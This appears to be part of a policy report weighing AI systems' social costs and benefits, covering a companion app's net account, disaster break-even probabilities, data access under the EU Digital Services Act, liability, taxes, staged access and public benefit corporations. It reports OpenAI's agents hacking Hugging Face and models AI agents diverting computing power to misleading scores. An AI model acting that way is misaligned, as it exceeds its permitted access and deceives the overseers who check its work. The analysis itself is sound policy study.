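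The remaining effects fall on outsiders. Scammers use the app's characters to take $30 million from people, but would have taken $20 million with other tools, so the app adds $10 million in losses. Power plants that supply the app do $1 million of damage. Each user's closest friend or partner now sees a little less of them, and that person's life satisfaction falls by an average of 0.002 points. That adds up to 2,000 wellbeing-years, or $30 million.

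| Effect ($ million) | Pessimistic | Central | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's profit | +20 | +20 | +20 |
| Competitors' lost profit | –10 | –6 | –2 |
| Users' consumer surplus | +50 | +80 | +110 |
| Late nights users regret | –30 | –15 | –5 |
| Mental health crises | –15 | –5 | 0 |
| Fraud | –20 | –10 | –5 |
| Pollution | –1 | –1 | –1 |
| Friends and partners | –75 | –30 | 0 |
| **Total** | **–81** | **+33** | **+117** |

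The central estimate is a net gain of $33 million. The outer columns exaggerate the uncertainty because the estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are unrelated, we can roughly combine them by squaring each gap from the central figure, adding the squares and taking the square root. This gives a range from minus $25 million to plus $77 million. The app probably does more good than harm, but we can't rule out the opposite.

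The effect on friends and partners is the least certain figure, because the chatbot trials in earlier sections surveyed users about their own well-being but did not survey the people around them. If only this figure varies and the others stay at their central values, the total changes as follows.

| Average fall in friends' life satisfaction (points out of 10) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|
| 0 | +63 |
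| 0.002 | +33 |
| 0.0042 | 0 |
| 0.005 | –12 |
| 0.01 | –87 |

The total changes sign when the average loss per friend reaches 0.0042 points, equivalent to one friend in about 240 losing a whole point and the rest losing nothing. Nobody would notice a change that small in everyday life. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, an ordinary randomised comparison would need about 3.6 million friends in each group to detect it reliably. The app has a million users, so no trial of it could settle whether the total is positive or negative.

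The choice of weights or comparison can also turn the total into a net loss. In the central estimate, the fraud, pollution and harm to friends cost outsiders $41 million. The total is negative if an analyst weights harm to people who never chose the app more than 1.8 times as heavily as other gains and losses, or compares the app with a feasible safer version that would have left society $50 million better off.

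### Harms without a price

Some losses, such as wrongful arrests, discrimination and the exposure of private conversations, don't belong in the table because most people wouldn't accept any exchange rate for them. Faivre and Cen consider such rights-based harms poor candidates for taxation, and they are similarly hard to price in a net account.

Leaving out harms that are hard to price counts them as zero, which is worse than a rough guess. It is better to list them separately and work out what dollar value would turn the total negative. Suppose the companion app also leaks the private conversations of 2,000 users. Dividing the $33 million gain by 2,000 gives $16,500, so the total is positive only if the average harm per affected user is less than that, which readers can judge for themselves.

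This doesn't satisfy people who believe that some rights should hold whatever the total. They would treat a right as a limit on what an operator may do, and use the account only to choose among systems that respect it. Under that view, a face-recognition system could be unacceptable if police jailed innocent people because they didn't check its matches, even if it helped solve enough crimes to produce a large net gain.

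### When a rare disaster dominates

The fraud figure in the account is fairly stable because it is the sum of thousands of small crimes. With severe weaponisation, a system might contribute to no large attacks for many years and then to one that costs more than the system ever earned, so the harm in a typical year is a poor guide to the yearly average.

Let *B* be what the system is worth to society in a year after subtracting ordinary harms, *D* the extra damage it does if a disaster occurs, and *p* the chance of a disaster that year. Society's average gain is *B − pD*, which is zero when:

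**break-even probability = B/D**

Suppose software that finds flaws in other programs is worth $200 million a year. An attack on a power grid would cost $10 billion without the software and $50 billion with it, because the attackers could find more weak points. The software adds $40 billion to the cost of an attack, so the break-even probability of an attack is 0.5% a year, or one attack every 200 years. If attacks are more frequent than that, the software does more harm than good on average.

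| Damage the system adds | Break-even probability per year |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 20% |
| $40 billion | 0.5% |
| $1 trillion | 0.02% |

If the software makes an attack more likely rather than more damaging, the same formula applies to the increase in probability, with the full $50 billion as the damage. The break-even increase is then 0.4 percentage points. Defenders also use such software, and the attacks they prevent shrink that increase or make it negative. Someone who thinks one huge loss is worse than many small losses with the same total would set a lower threshold.

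Past incidents can't show which side of the threshold a system is on. If the true probability of a disaster were 1% a year, the software in the example would cost society an average of $200 million a year but still have a 90% chance of causing no disaster in its first ten years. Ruling out a probability above 0.5% a year with 95% confidence would take about 600 years without a disaster. Companies replace their models within months, and attackers learn, so even a long record would come from conditions that no longer exist.

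Smaller attacks are hard to measure too, because criminals don't report their attempts and victims may never notice the ones that fail. When Mengesha and colleagues applied their method to cyberattacks and deepfake scams, they could not tell whether the danger per attempt was rising or falling. They could classify voice-cloning fraud only by counting everyone who might receive a call instead of the people criminals had targeted.

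The alternative is to break a disaster into steps and estimate each one. If ten capable groups each make one serious attempt a year, the software reaches the 0.4-point threshold by raising each attempt's chance of success by 0.04 points, for example from 0.10% to 0.14%. Researchers can't observe a difference that small, but they can test how much the software helps with a single step, such as breaking into a copy of a control system. Experts would still have to judge how often attackers try and how the steps fit together, and their answers could easily differ by a factor of ten.

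### The research that is missing

Most of the gaps in the account exist because nobody has done or published the necessary studies. Large platforms constantly compare versions of their products on randomly chosen users, but they usually measure outcomes such as clicks and time spent. They could also ask some of those users about sleep, mood and regret and, with permission, ask the users' friends. They have enough users to study rare harms too. Distinguishing a rate of three mental health crises per 10,000 people from a rate of two would take about 390,000 people in each group. A company with 100 million users could run a study that large, but a university could not.

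To measure collective effects such as the TikTok trap, researchers could randomise whole schools or towns instead of individuals. The cost is a loss of precision, because people in the same place resemble one another. With *m* people in each community and a correlation of *ρ* between them, the sample is worth less by a factor of:

**1 + (m − 1) × ρ**

In a trial with 100 schools of 500 students and a correlation of 0.02, the factor is about 11, so the 50,000 students provide about as much information as 4,600 unrelated people. Adding schools helps much more than adding students to each school.

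New safety rules could provide this kind of trial almost for free. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) reports that Meta has agreed, subject to court approval, to default time limits and late-night restrictions for American teenagers as part of a multi-billion-dollar settlement. If Meta introduced these changes in a random order across school districts, researchers could compare districts that had them with districts still waiting. If every teenager gets them on the same day, it will be much harder to tell whether the changes worked.

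Follow-up also needs to last for years. A company could help at little cost by keeping a small, randomly chosen group on an older design, though this would be hard to justify if the older design turned out to be dangerous.

Incident records would be far more useful if companies published how much people use each product and for what. Abraham and colleagues could use miles driven for self-driving cars, but for deepfakes they had to use the number of programmers who had bookmarked the relevant software. Records of near misses would help too. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* recommends measuring how often a system fails separately from how often a failure leads to harm, and suggests that researchers get the data directly from the organisations that use the systems. Aviation has a confidential reporting scheme for near misses, but healthcare AI and content moderation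 have nothing as standardised.

For weaponisation, the most valuable missing number is how much AI raises an attacker's chance of success. Researchers can study this by giving volunteers a harmless stand-in task, such as finding a planted flaw in a test network, and letting a random half use AI. If AI raised the success rate from 10% to 20%, about 200 volunteers in each group would be enough to detect the difference. One limitation is that volunteers are not experienced criminals. Researchers would also have to repeat the tests for each major model, because the results become outdated as models improve.

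### What access rules have yielded

Researchers have lost some of their access to social media data. Boutopoulou notes that Twitter ended free access for academics in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking what spreads on its platforms, in 2024.

The European Union's Digital Services Act is the most ambitious attempt to replace voluntary access to data with a legal right. It places special duties on platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population visit each month. Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act* that these companies must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their services, including serious harm to people's physical and mental wellbeing. They must also pay for independent audits, publish a database of their advertising and give researchers access to data. In August 2026 the European Commission added ChatGPT to the services with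 these duties, classing it as a search engine because the law has no category for large AI services.

The risk assessments and audits now appear every year. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes them as legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand. Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has built a searchable library of them. Outsiders can learn from the reports which dangers a company admits to and what it says it has done about them. But the law requires companies to cover risks and how to reduce them, not benefits, so even a thorough report won't contain everything needed to weigh benefits against harms.

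Access to data has come more slowly. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, explains that researchers who study systemic risk can ask a platform for public data, or apply through a national regulator for data that isn't public, such as the results of a platform's internal experiments. Coimisiún na Meán handles most of these applications because most of the large platforms have their European base in Ireland.

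*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), an account of a talk by the researcher Katrin Weller, reports that regulators had not approved any requests for non-public data by mid-September 2026. Few researchers had succeeded with requests for public data either. Platforms disagree about which data counts as public, and researchers comparing several platforms must apply to each one separately. Regulators have a reason to be careful, since the files may contain private messages or medical worries, but a model can be obsolete before a researcher gets permission to study it.

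Enforcement may widen access somewhat. On July 16, 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan to meet its duties on transparency and researcher access and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026).

Laws that require companies to report AI incidents will add less to the public record than their names suggest. Mengesha and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act covers serious incidents involving "high-risk" systems and the most powerful general-purpose models, but gives authorities no mandate to pool the reports or publish them. California's law, and a New York law that takes effect in 2027, apply to only a handful of leading developers and mainly cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. Neither requires companies to publish their reports. None of these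 laws would produce a count of regretted late nights or neglected friends, the harms that determined whether the companion app's total was a net benefit or a net harm.

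## Liability, taxes and access rules that make operators bear the cost

Accurately documenting the companion app's harms wouldn't by itself change how its operator behaves, because the operator would still keep the profit while others bore the loss. Courts and governments can make the operator pay for the harm, or block a product's release until the operator makes it safer. Both measures are meant to make the operator's most profitable choice also the best one for society.

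### A charge equal to the harm

A *Pigouvian tax*, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, makes a company pay an amount equal to the harm its activity does to outsiders. Court-ordered damages can have the same effect if the company expects to pay them.

Suppose a chatbot would earn its maker $30 million and give users $10 million of consumer surplus, but cause $50 million of harm to outsiders. Safeguards costing $15 million would cut the harm to $10 million. Society loses $10 million if the company launches without the safeguards and gains $15 million if it launches with them. The table, in millions of dollars, shows what the company does when a regulator charges it for some share of the true harm.

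| Charge as share of true harm | Profit without safeguards | Profit with safeguards | Company's choice | Effect on society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 15 | Launch without | –10 |
| 25% | 17.5 | 12.5 | Launch without | –10 |
| 100% | –20 | 5 | Launch with | +15 |
| 200% | –70 | –5 | Don't launch | 0 |

The charge doesn't have to match the harm exactly. In this example, the company makes the right choice at any charge between about 38% and 150% of the true harm.

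Even a charge that exactly matches the harm can stop a product that benefits society overall, because the company pays for all the harm but doesn't receive all the benefit. If no safeguards existed and the harm were $35 million, society would gain a net $5 million from the chatbot. The company would lose $5 million and cancel it, unless it could charge users more.

A charge also loses its force when the harm exceeds what the company owns:

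**average payment = chance of disaster × the smaller of the harm and the company's assets**

If a company with $2 billion sells software that has a 1% chance each year of causing a $50 billion disaster, the average harm is $500 million a year. The company can pay at most $2 billion, so its average payment is only $20 million a year. Spending $100 million a year to halve the risk would save society $250 million a year but the company only $10 million, so the company won't do it.

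Compulsory insurance would make more money available to pay claims against the company. The insurer could also charge more for riskier products, but only if it could identify them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that whoever can best observe AI agents in real time is best placed to price their liability, and notes that ElevenLabs launched an insured voice agent in February 2026. Other insurers have excluded generative AI from their coverage since January 2026. Bauer (2026), in *Three Ceilings*, looked at six kinds of expert service in four jurisdictions. He calculates that in eight of the 24 cases, these exclusions turned firms' ability to pay into a tighter limit than legal rules.

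In a model by Chen, a partial remedy is to make companies pay more than the actual harm for ordinary accidents, so that they don't give AI too much autonomy. In the same model, direct limits can work better than liability for extreme risks.

### When a customer misuses the product

In the United States, someone hurt by a company's AI product would usually sue for a *tort*. AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) explains that torts cover nearly every private lawsuit except those for breach of contract. Under the tort of *negligence*, a victim has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Under *strict liability*, the company has to pay even if it took reasonable care.

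Software makers have rarely had to worry about tort liability. According to Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, most tort liability concerns physical harm, nobody has settled what reasonable care means for a software developer, and customers sign contracts in which developers disclaim all liability. A scam victim who never used the product has not signed such a contract, but still has to show what the developer should have done differently.

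Courts may be getting stricter about what an operator's own system tells people. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves. It is harder to hold a company liable when a criminal misuses its system, because the criminal, not the company, directly harms the victim.

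The case for holding the developer liable anyway is that the criminal often can't be found or can't pay, while the developer can make misuse harder. *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, defends this view against a commenter who called it "an absurd overreach" that ignores people's agency. Another commenter objected that liability for the September 11 attacks would have bankrupted Boeing. Airliners are worth far more to society than Boeing earns from them, so a rule that bankrupted the company could do more harm than good.

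Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), prefers negligence for this reason. A court deciding whether a developer took reasonable care can consider benefits to other people, whereas under strict liability it counts only the harm. To make negligence easier to prove, Ramakrishnan would let a victim's case reach a jury without further proof of carelessness if a model behaved in a way closely analogous to a crime. Porcaro, in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* (2026), prefers strict liability. Writing after OpenAI admitted that its agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, he argues that some of the risk to digital infrastructure will remain whatever developers do. If so, a victim could lose a negligence case because the developer had been careful.

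Both kinds of liability can discourage a company from looking for problems. Internal test results may later help a victim prove that the company knew of a danger, so Ramakrishnan expects developers to investigate and disclose less. The fictional X-corp had the same incentive, since it was better off if nobody wrote the report. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability alone is not enough and wants regulators or independent experts to check developers' work before anyone gets hurt.

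Supporters of liability reply that with it, officials don't have to prescribe safety standards from a distance. The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms* describes this argument as law professor Gabriel Weil's. But Weil (2026) argues in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* that the current rules are too weak. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, also supports liability but objects when people use it as an argument against regulation.

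*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme that would protect developers from tort lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI. To qualify, a developer would have to meet a heightened standard of care, as judged by a private body that the government authorises and oversees. Several such bodies would compete on cost and methods, with safeguards to stop them competing by being lenient. They would examine the whole company rather than one model, because models change almost weekly. The protection would not extend to civil rights or consumer protection law.

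Ball's scheme could ease the problem Ramakrishnan describes, since developers with less to fear from lawsuits have less reason to avoid looking for dangers. But a certified company has no financial reason to exceed the standard. If another $2 million of safeguards would prevent $10 million of fraud but the standard doesn't require them, victims bear the loss. Companies will also join only if they face a credible threat of lawsuits. If software makers can already avoid most liability by contract, few will accept inspections to escape the rest.

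Courts must also decide whether to hold the developer of a model liable or the company that deploys it. De Chiara, Manna and Singh, in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, find that making the deploying company liable is worthwhile only if it then monitors the system. For example, a clinic that can check a chatbot's advice is a good candidate for liability, but a clinic that cannot check it would only be paying for somebody else's mistake.

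### When full liability is too much

*Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models a bank and an attacker who both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank repairs the flaws it finds, while the attacker needs only one to break in. The bank searches harder when it bears more of the harm. But an attacker who expects the flaws to disappear will hurry, and the extra defence can then cost more than the harm it prevents.

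In this invented example, a break-in does $100 million of harm to the bank's customers. The table gives the chance of a break-in.

| Bank's spending | Attacker keeps usual pace | Attacker hurries |
|---|---|---|
| $4 million | 20% | 26% |
| $9 million | 11% | 16% |

A bank that must pay for half the harm spends $4 million on defence, and the attacker has no reason to hurry. The average harm is $20 million, so the total cost to society is $24 million. A bank that must pay for all the harm spends $9 million on defence. This would lower the total to $20 million if the attacker didn't react, but the attacker hurries and the total is $25 million, so partial liability is better.

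*Staged access* can reverse this result by giving defenders the AI model before anyone else. Suppose the bank finishes its repairs before the attacker starts. Spending $4 million then leaves a 12% chance of a break-in, and spending $9 million leaves 6%. Full liability now costs society $15 million, and half liability costs $16 million. Gans finds that full liability is best when the head start is long enough, at least if the bank's software is only slightly exposed to begin with.

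A head start also makes other users wait. In the example, it lowers the total cost from $24 million to $15 million, so it is worthwhile if the delay costs those users less than $9 million. When delay is expensive, a shorter head start with partial liability can be better. A head start works only while attackers lack a comparable tool, and the attackers behind the recent rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks were already using open models and resold access.

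*Gans on Liability and Pricing of Dual-Use AI* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) describes a second model by Gans, in which the AI provider is liable instead. The provider sells the same AI to attackers, defenders and ordinary users, and liability raises the price for all of them. If attackers and defenders both use less of it, attacks are as likely to succeed as before, but both sides waste fewer resources. However, victims who expect compensation defend themselves less, so liability can increase harm while making society better off overall. The higher price also drives away some ordinary users, and if there are many ordinary users and only one provider, the best level of liability can be zero.

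In the model, the case for liability is stronger when providers can add guardrails that block attacks without hindering ordinary users. Suppose a provider could gain $10 million in sales to attackers by being the only one without guardrails, and those attackers would do $200 million of harm. The provider will remove its guardrails if it has to pay for less than 5% of that harm. Strong competition increases the incentive to remove them. A law requiring every provider to have guardrails would make liability unnecessary in the model, though in practice somebody would have to check that the guardrails worked.

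### Choosing what to tax

A tax applies even if no victim sues. Faivre and Cen point out that governments already know how to collect and audit taxes, and that the US Congress can pass one with a simple majority. They propose taxing different things for different harms.

| Harm | What a government could tax | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Strain on power and water supplies | Electricity or water that data centres use, or capacity they reserve | A gallon of water does more harm in a dry region |
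| Lost payroll taxes when AI replaces workers | Companies' purchases of AI services | Also taxes AI that helps workers, and misses models a company builds itself |
| Use of creative work in training | Human-made training data or AI profits, with credits for paying creators | Credits can favour a few large deals or many tiny payments, depending on what earns them |
| Misuse of powerful general-purpose models | Unusually high profits | Raises money but doesn't reward a company for preventing misuse |

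Small choices in how a tax is designed change what a company does. A tax on electricity encourages it to build more efficient models, while a tax on reserved capacity encourages steadier, more predictable demand. Unless the law earmarks the revenue for the people harmed, they may never receive any of it.

Faivre and Cen object to taxing privacy loss and discrimination partly because they are hard to measure, and partly because a tax implies that some discrimination is acceptable if the company pays for it. If software that discriminates against tenants earned a landlord $5 million and incurred a $4 million tax, the landlord would keep using it. A tax can also trivialise a victim's loss when that loss is much larger than any realistic payment.

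Companies can avoid a tax by moving the taxed work elsewhere, which economists call leakage. Suppose a data centre's power supply does $8 million of damage a year, and the state taxes the owner that amount. If the owner moves the work to a state with dirtier power and no such tax, the damage rises to $12 million and the tax raises nothing. Taxing purchases of AI instead reduces this problem, because customers move less easily than computing does.

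A tax can also slow useful innovation. Taxing all training, for example, would discourage companies from adapting a general model to their own needs, even though adapting it may make it safer or more accurate. Faivre and Cen also warn of slower productivity growth and an advantage for foreign competitors. Lost output is a good objection to a tax that exceeds the harm or falls on the wrong activity, but not to every tax, since a tax on a harmful activity is meant to reduce that activity. AI companies have the money to lobby for exemptions, so the final law may fall mainly on smaller firms.

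### Testing before full release

Taxes and damages influence a company through what it expects to pay, so they can fail if it underestimates the harm it will cause. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) study a developer who expects less harm than the regulator does.

Suppose a product is worth $100 million, all of which goes to the developer, and will do either $400 million of harm or none. The developer thinks there is a 10% chance of harm, and the regulator thinks 40%. If the developer must pay for any harm, it expects to pay $40 million, so it releases the product. If the regulator's estimate is right, society loses $60 million on average. If a trial with 1% of users would reveal whether the product is harmful, releasing it to everyone else only after a good result would gain society about $59 million on average, by the same estimate.

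Charging the developer in advance for the harm the regulator expects can correct the developer's decision about full release. But an optimistic developer expects good results from a trial and may run one that is too large. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend that the regulator either approve the product or order a trial of a set size, then use the trial's results to decide whether to permit full release or withdraw the product. Britain's financial regulator has let firms test new products on limited groups of customers since 2015, and more than 50 other financial regulators have copied it.

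The model treats the regulator's beliefs as society's, so it can't show what happens when the regulator is wrong. It also assumes that a developer can withdraw a product after the trial, which is impossible for an AI model whose weights people have already downloaded. A short trial would miss harms that take years to appear, such as weakened friendships.

### What markets correct by themselves

In Pinter's model of AI agents that divert computing capacity to misleading scores, falling wages are one check on the diversion that doesn't require government action. When agents divert capacity, firms have less useful AI for their staff to work with, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI work more profitable, and because the agents care partly about profit, they divert less.

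The check weakens as the risk of a disaster grows. A disaster would destroy part of the firms' income but not the agents' scores, so a higher risk makes useful work less attractive to the agents and encourages more diversion. The economy can then settle at either a low or a high level of diversion. When Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible numbers, their central estimates produced only the low level. These estimates are guesses, so they offer mild reassurance at best.

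Pinter's two-sector example also complicates the case for a general tax on AI capacity, because a small charge on one sector makes people better off and the same kind of charge on the other makes them worse off. Paying to check agents' work doesn't always help either. If all firms check more, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which undoes some of the benefit. In the model, shifting a little money from new AI capacity to checking helps because it reduces diversion and the risk of disaster without reducing useful production.

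### Companies that promise to benefit the public

OpenAI and Anthropic are *public benefit corporations*, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a study for the AI Now Institute, compares them with Google, an ordinary for-profit corporation, and concludes that all three resolve "any tensions in favor of financial interest".

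That is too sweeping. Anthropic refused to drop its two restrictions on the Pentagon's use of Claude, even though refusing put a lot of its business at risk. But that doesn't prove the company's legal structure led it to refuse, since the founders of an ordinary company could have done the same.

The public can do little to enforce such a mission. The investment firm Variant's *AI Governance* explains that Delaware, where many American companies are registered, requires only that directors consider the public benefit, and doesn't let the public sue. Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's mission failed in 2026 because he filed it too late, so the court never ruled on whether the mission was binding. According to LexBlog, this legal form was designed to protect directors who put a mission ahead of profit, but it can also protect directors who move a company founded on a mission towards profit.

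Anthropic has an extra safeguard, a trust whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company's performance. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, reports that, according to the company's stock-market filing, the trust elects three of the seven directors. Other shareholders elect three more, and the founders hold a majority of those shareholders' votes. The trust nominates the seventh director, but a committee that the founders are expected to control must approve the nominee. The trustees can therefore put pressure on the company but may be unable to remove a majority of the board.

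OpenAI made more specific promises to the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it restructured in 2025. Directors may consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide on safety and security, and a committee of its parent nonprofit can halt a release. The committee's chair testified that it had formally asked for two delays, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). But the power to halt a release is of little use if the committee doesn't know what is happening at the company. OpenAI itself took about a week to realise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are part-time, has its own staff to oversee the company.

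Going public will add to the financial pressure on the companies, but it will also require them to disclose more. In *Coming Soon* (2026), which announced the AI Now study, Lévesque expects securities law and activist shareholders to give outsiders new ways to hold the companies to what they say. These methods are better suited to exposing a false statement than to showing that a product does more harm than good.

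### What each rule has to measure

Liability requires a victim who can trace a loss to a product. Ordinary tort law already covers some of these cases, and the German ruling against Google shows that a court can attribute an AI system's words to its operator. But nobody will sue because a friend spends slightly less time with them, even if a million of these losses outweigh the operator's profit.

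A tax needs to be based on something easy to count that rises and falls with the harm. Virginia's lawmakers have approved a tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use, apparently the first in the US, according to Faivre and Cen. Ohio's 85% rule is a utility charge, not a tax, but it also uses a number that the utility and its customer already record. Neither electricity use nor capacity measures harm, so a flat rate would charge the same for power from a wind farm as for power from a gas turbine with untreated exhaust.

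Testing before release requires a trial that predicts what will happen when everyone has the product. For the most advanced models, California's SB 53 comes closest to requiring this testing. It penalises a developer that breaks its published safety framework, but the developer writes that framework itself and doesn't need a regulator's approval to release a model. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI wrote a separate, narrower framework to comply with the law. That framework leaves out OpenAI's commitment to stop developing a model further once it reaches a critical level of capability.

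The EU's new ban on AI systems that lack safeguards against making non-consensual sexual images is the law closest to Gans's guardrail requirement. A regulator can enforce it by checking whether the safeguards work, without putting a price on the victims' suffering. Such a rule therefore suits harms that taxes handle badly, but only where lawmakers can specify in advance what a system must not do.
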